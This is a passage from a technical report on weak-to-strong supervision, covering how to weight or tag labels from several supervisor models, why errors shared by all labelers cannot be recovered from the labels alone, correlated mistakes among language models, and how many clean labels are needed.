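| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 68.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| US medical exam, after training on Indian ones | 25.7 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
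| Harmless replies, after training on helpful ones | 59.8 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

(The last row shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies to comparison replies. The other rows show accuracy, in percent.)

On unfamiliar data, Jeon and colleagues report relative gains in PGR over the best rival methods of 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for preferences. On images, the average PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%, which corresponds to about two points of accuracy. They also measure PGR from the supervisors' average accuracy, so a student that only matched the best supervisor would score above zero.

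In most runs, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although RAVEN had no true labels to identify it. The reason is visible in the loss. With the student held fixed, the loss is

Σᵢ θᵢ · Cᵢ

where θᵢ is supervisor i's weight and Cᵢ is how badly its labels match the student's predictions. Lowering the loss therefore moves weight toward the supervisor that the student agrees with most. The researchers' explanation assumes that the average of all the supervisors already resembles the best one.

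That assumption can fail. Suppose two novices and one expert label the 1,000-question example from the start of the report. They agree on the easy questions and the trick questions, so the student trains on those first. If its pretraining favors the right answers to the 300 hard questions, its answers will match the expert's, and the expert's weight will grow. If it instead learns the average label, its answers will match the novices', and its accuracy could end at 60% instead of 90%. RAVEN sometimes chose the wrong supervisor, and in those runs the supervisors' accuracies varied more than usual, so a wrong choice was likely to reduce the student's accuracy substantially.

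Most of RAVEN's benefit seems to come from finding the best supervisor. On the three image datasets, RAVEN averaged 52.0%, while a student trained only on the best supervisor, identified using true labels, averaged 51.7%. Giving every supervisor a separate weight on every example lowered RAVEN's average to 50.1%, probably because so many weights are hard to learn. Li and Cai show that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the most useful one for a given student.

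### What merging loses and when it is worth it

Merging labels from supervisors of different sizes can hide a trend. Suppose four supervisors, from smallest to largest, have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Only the largest answers yes to one question, while the smallest and the second largest answer yes to another. Both merged labels are 40% yes, so the student treats the questions alike. But only the first pattern suggests that a still larger supervisor might also answer yes. A student trained on labels tagged with supervisor size could learn the difference.

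Merging also fixes the choice of whom to trust before training, whereas the developer of a tagged student can still switch supervisors afterwards.

Keeping each supervisor's labels separate can help even when the labels aren't tagged by source. Cui and colleagues tested students on extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken commands. Without the confidence term, the student's F1 score was 0.671 when five supervisors jointly chose one answer for each command, and 0.716 when it trained on all five answers separately. The researchers suspect that one poor supervisor made the joint choices worse.

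Merging labels works better when supervisors are about equally accurate and their mistakes are largely independent. If five supervisors are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A student that perfectly imitates each supervisor is right only 75% of the time when asked for any one supervisor's label, and source tags make this imitation easier.

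The developer can still take a vote after training by having the tagged student answer once under each tag and combining the answers. The network for grading eye photographs combined the predictions of its 31 modeled doctors this way. But this takes five runs per question and works only if the student has learned to predict each supervisor's labels well, which it may not have done if each supervisor gave few labels. If every supervisor has labeled every training question, the developer can combine those labels directly, without using the student to model the vote.

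### An experiment with supervisors of four sizes

A brief search found no study that tags labels with the supervisor's size or accuracy and then asks the trained model for a stronger supervisor's labels. Existing models would be enough to run one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the four smaller ones could supervise the largest.

Each supervisor would train on true labels, then label a random sample of new questions, so that no model size is associated only with hard or easy questions. During training, the student's prompt would include the size of the model that gave the label. At test time, the prompt would give the size as "14 billion". Researchers could then compare the student with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on true labels, which is the ceiling in the PGR formula. The floor should be the 8-billion-parameter supervisor's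 accuracy, so that a student gets no credit for matching the best supervisor it learned from.

Suppose that on one kind of yes/no question, the four supervisors, from smallest to largest, are right 10%, 18%, 30% and 45% of the time. All four are usually wrong, but the log-odds of a right answer rise by about 0.67 with each step up in size. One more step gives 61%, so a student that extended the trend would usually be right. If larger supervisors are instead more likely to repeat some popular misconception, extending the trend makes the answer worse. The researchers should therefore report results on such questions separately.

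Several comparisons would show where any gain came from:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sizes assigned to labels at random | whether the sizes have to match the labels |
| No sizes shown | whether the tags improve on the blend |
| Same student, asked for "8 billion" | whether going beyond the data helps |
| Only the best supervisor's existing labels | whether the weaker supervisors' labels add anything |
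| As many labels from the best supervisor as from all four | whether the weaker supervisors are worth using at all |
| RAVEN on the same labels | whether a tag beats learned weights |

The two comparisons with the best supervisor alone could give different results, because a developer can often get more strong labels just by running that supervisor on more questions.

A high score for the "14 billion" request wouldn't show that the student had extended the trend, because it could ignore the trend and report what it already knows. To test this, researchers could leave out the 8-billion-parameter supervisor, train on the other three, and ask for "8 billion". They would then check the questions that the real 8-billion-parameter model gets wrong but the student could answer before training. A student that extends the trend should tend to reproduce those mistakes, while one that treats the tag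 as a request for the truth should answer correctly.

With only four sizes, a student could also memorize the tags as four unrelated names instead of learning that they form a scale. Saving supervisors at several points during training would supply more grades. The developer could then tag labels with the supervisor's measured accuracy instead of its size. This requires some true labels, but it lets the developer request "100%" at test time. With size tags, the developer can request a better supervisor but not an ideal one, because no model size means "always right".

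## Errors that every labeler shares

When every supervisor gets a question wrong, the labels contain no information about how a supervisor with 100% accuracy would answer it. More labels and better tags don't change this, which can be shown in two lines of algebra.

### Why the labels cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose the answers are numbers, such as the width of a tumor in millimeters. Write f for the true answer and eⱼ for labeler j's error. The labeler's answer is then

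gⱼ = f + eⱼ

Now take any function h of the question, add it to the truth, and subtract it from every labeler's error:

gⱼ = (f + h) + (eⱼ − h)

The labels are unchanged, so, as Li and Cai point out, any procedure that uses only the labels must behave the same way whether the truth is f or f + h. A student that imitates every labeler perfectly has learned each gⱼ, but the gⱼ don't determine f.

Suppose one radiologist measures a tumor at 22 mm and another at 24 mm. The tumor might be 23 mm wide, with errors of −1 and +1 mm, or 30 mm wide, with errors of −8 and −6 mm. From the disagreement we can work out only that the errors differ by 2 mm, because the true width cancels when we subtract one measurement from the other: g₁ − g₂ = e₁ − e₂.

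Yes/no questions have the same problem. If everyone's answers to the 100 trick questions in the 1,000-question example were right, the experts' accuracy would be 100% instead of 90%, but the labels would be the same.

Combining the labelers doesn't remove an error they all share either. Any combination whose weights add up to 1 keeps that error, as the expert-minus-novice contrast does.

### Identical labels that call for opposite weights

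One might hope that a shared error at least leaves the labelers' ranking alone, so that a developer could still find the best ones. Li and Cai give an example where it doesn't. Each question has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Two weak supervisors give the labels

g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student can use u and z but not v. In world A the truth is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. The supervisors' labels are the same in both worlds.

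A student trained on supervisor 1 learns 2u + z, because v averages out. A student trained on supervisor 2 learns −2u + z. If the developer mixes the labels with weight t on supervisor 1 and 1 − t on supervisor 2, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z. Its mean squared error is

(4t − 2.5)² + 2 in world A, and (4t − 1.5)² + 2 in world B

The best t is therefore 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B.

| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
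|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student, weights 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| Student, weights 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |
| Student, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student trained on true labels | 1 | 1 |

Training on supervisor 1 is the wrong choice in world A, where the student does worse than its supervisor, and the right one in world B, where it does better. Li and Cai prove that, without clean labels, no way of choosing the weights can guarantee a better result across both worlds than equal weights.

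The best mixture still has an error of 2, while true labels would give 1. The difference comes from z. Both supervisors include z in their labels although it is unrelated to the truth in either world, and no weights can remove it. In this example, this shared mistake adds more error (1) than not knowing which supervisor to favor (0.25).

### Errors that the student doesn't inherit

The supervisors' use of v disappeared in training because the student couldn't represent it. Li and Cai show more generally that the harm a supervisor does depends on which of its errors the student can represent. Suppose one supervisor's error is u + v, with a mean squared error of 2, and another's is 2v, with a mean squared error of 4. The same student inherits u from the first supervisor and no error from the second, so the second is the better teacher even though its mean squared error is twice as large.

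In another of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases. The student's average squared error is 3 if most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if most of it lies inside.

If a doctor grades scans too harshly late in the day, a student model that sees only the scans can't reproduce an error that depends on the time, so it learns at most a small constant shift. But if a doctor always mistakes a certain shadow for a tumor, the student learns to make the same mistake.

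This is somewhat reassuring about shared errors, but probably not very reassuring for large networks, which can represent most mistakes that depend on the content of the question. Li and Cai's proofs also require a linear student and squared error, and their experiments use simulated data. In one constructed set of supervisors, accuracy and usefulness to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when the errors were unstructured, but only 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how large the gap is in practice.

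### Inferring reliability from agreement

The classic way to estimate reliability without true answers comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure errors in patient records. Their method starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guess as the truth and work out how often each labeler gives each answer when the truth is yes and when it is no.
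2. Use those rates to update the guess. The probability that the truth is c is proportional to p(c) · Πⱼ P(labeler j's answer | c), where p(c) is how common c is overall.

The method repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. It works well when labelers err independently, because a careless labeler then disagrees with the others more often than a careful one does.

The method can go wrong when it takes the product in step 2. Suppose three labelers, each right 70% of the time, all answer yes to a question where yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, the odds of yes are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If two of them copy the third, the probability is still 70%. The method computes 93% in both cases, and the next round of step 1 then rates all three as more reliable than they are. This is how the method comes to rate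 the novices as never wrong in the 1,000-question example.

Three labelers giving yes/no answers are usually too few to check the independence assumption. The model has seven adjustable numbers (one for how common yes is, and two per labeler), and the data provide seven independent frequencies, so the model can usually fit the data perfectly whether or not the assumption holds.

In the model, swapping yes and no in the hidden truth and adjusting every labeler's error rates to match also leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. Users of the method rule out the swapped version by assuming that labelers are mostly right, but that assumption fails wherever all the labelers make the same error.

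Li and Cai work out what such a method would need to choose weights for a student. Each supervisor's error must be uncorrelated with what students of the other supervisors learn. If this condition holds and there are at least three supervisors, the labels generally determine everything needed to find the best weights except for one overall scale. Ordinary independence of the errors isn't enough, because two errors can be unrelated overall but still related in the part that the student learns. A shared error can easily break the condition, and nobody can verify it from the labels alone.

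### How often models are wrong together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. On the main set of 1,000 questions, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8% and Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%.

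Kohli converts the average correlation φ between two models' errors into a number of effectively independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the effective number of independent models is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering made the correlation stronger.

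For source tags, the important questions are the ones that every labeler gets wrong. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 questions, though we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 such failures by 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions.

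| Questions | Models | Share that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 5.1% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 1.6% |
| General exam questions | 37 | about 1.3% |

Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which look just like errors that every model makes. Kohli's key also hides shared errors, because it records what most people said and so counts a mistake that most people make as correct.

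In the legal test, when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a 15-model vote scored only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. A source tag can help with those if somebody knows which model to trust, but it can't help with the remaining 1.6% of questions, which every model got wrong.

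### Similar mistakes and weak-to-strong gains

A shared error does more damage if the student is also inclined to make it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how alike two models' mistakes are with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.)

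One study trained student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisor models with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more a student's mistakes resembled its supervisor's before training, the less the student improved (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models. After adjusting for that gap, it was −0.35, which is weaker but still unlikely to be chance.

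Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. If the trend continues, stronger supervisors will make fewer errors than weak ones, but a larger share of those errors will be common to the supervisors and the student.

Quality tags can have the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

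### Raters who share a state of mind

Human raters can share errors because they share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of the labels come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the pooled preference shifts toward that reply by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift.

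Correlation between raters also makes the shift harder to measure, though it doesn't make it larger. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

A 3-point shift in preference can greatly change a chatbot's behavior. In the Bradley-Terry model, moving a preference from 50% to 53% changes the difference in reward by 0.12. Training the chatbot divides that difference by the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty of 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the comforting reply rise by a factor of about 3.3.

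So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has directly measured how correlated preference raters are.

A tag such as "rater 17" wouldn't expose the shift if every rater were equally affected. A tag that recorded how long the rater had been working, or how many recent prompts were distressing, might expose it, because these vary within each rater's labels. Whether an error counts as shared therefore depends partly on what the tags record. With tags for time worked, a developer could ask the model for the preferences of a rater who had just started work, assuming that rested raters judge better.

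### What the student already knows

The analysis so far treats f and f + h as equally plausible, but a pretrained student may assign one of them a much higher probability before it sees any labels, because of what it learned about the world in pretraining. Even imprecise knowledge can be useful. In the example with two worlds, knowing only whether v raises or lowers the true answer is enough to choose the right weights.

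Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that students use such knowledge. They looked at test questions that the weak supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on true labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student still got 71.9% of these questions right.

This remedy assumes that the pretraining text doesn't contain the same error, or at least that it contains enough corrections. That is plausible for a mistake made at only one hospital, but much less so for a popular misconception. It is also doubtful when the labelers are language models, since they were trained on much the same text as the student. The remedy also requires the student to retain the correct knowledge while it trains on the labels, and EleutherAI's explanation of weak-to-strong generalization implies that enough consistent wrong labels will eventually erase it.

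### A tag that names the error

If somebody knows what the shared error is, they can describe it in the tags. Suppose every radiologist in the data tends to overlook tumors behind the heart. The developer could tag their labels "often misses tumors behind the heart" and ask at test time for a reader who "checks carefully behind the heart". The same tag could cover thousands of labels that nobody has time to correct. From the description, the student can learn where h is likely to differ from zero.

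As with the "ideal" tag, the labels don't determine how the student responds to the new description. The remedy therefore works only if the student understands the description, connects it with the task, and can find those tumors without having learned how from the labels. Inoculation prompting is the closest method that researchers have tested. A search found no experiment that applies a descriptive tag to a mistake that every labeler makes.

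The largest assumption is that somebody has noticed the error. A vague tag such as "sometimes makes mistakes" doesn't indicate where the errors are, so the student has only its prior knowledge to find them.

### How many clean labels are enough

Clean labels are the most dependable remedy, and the number needed depends on their purpose. Detecting a shared error takes few if the error is common. In the 1,000-question example, 29 randomly chosen clean labels have a 95% chance of including at least one trick question. About 20 are enough if the developer draws them only from questions on which all the labelers agree, since those include the trick questions. For an error that affects 1.3% of questions, the same chance requires about 230 clean labels chosen at random from all the questions.

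For choosing how much weight to give each supervisor, Li and Cai prove that n clean labels bring the student's expected squared error to within

v² · k / n

of the best achievable by weighting. Here v² is a bound on the average squared size of the clean labels, measured from any prior guess at the truth, and k is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With five supervisors and v² = 1, 100 clean labels bring the student within 0.04. The size of the student doesn't appear in the formula, and no method can improve on this rate in general.

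In the example with two worlds, the developer would multiply each clean label by u and average the results. The average tends toward +½ in world A and −½ in world B. With n noiseless clean labels, the expected excess error is at most 1/n, so five labels are enough to do better than equal weights.

Deciding which supervisors are worth training on can take more clean labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, the number needed to get all of these decisions right with 90% probability depended on the part of each supervisor's labels that the student couldn't learn. When that part was the same for every supervisor, it took 100 to 110 labels, regardless of the number of supervisors. When those parts were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256.

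These numbers are encouraging, but they apply to choosing among supervisors, which can't remove an error that all of them make. The developer has to use clean labels to teach the student a correction, and Li and Cai's guarantees don't cover methods that do this. How many clean labels this takes depends on how complicated the error is. If every radiologist measures tumors 2 mm too small, a handful will reveal the offset. If the 100 trick questions all rest on one misconception, a few corrected examples might fix the rest, but if they rest on 100 unrelated misconceptions, the developer may need a clean label for each one the student can't correct from its own knowledge.

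All of this assumes that the clean labels are unbiased. If their source has a bias b, they identify f + b rather than f, and the original problem returns. A panel of retina specialists is a good check on general ophthalmologists, but it can't reveal a sign of disease that both groups overlook. Clean labels are most useful when they come from a different kind of evidence, such as a biopsy, the later course of the disease, or, for a chess move, a strong engine's analysis.
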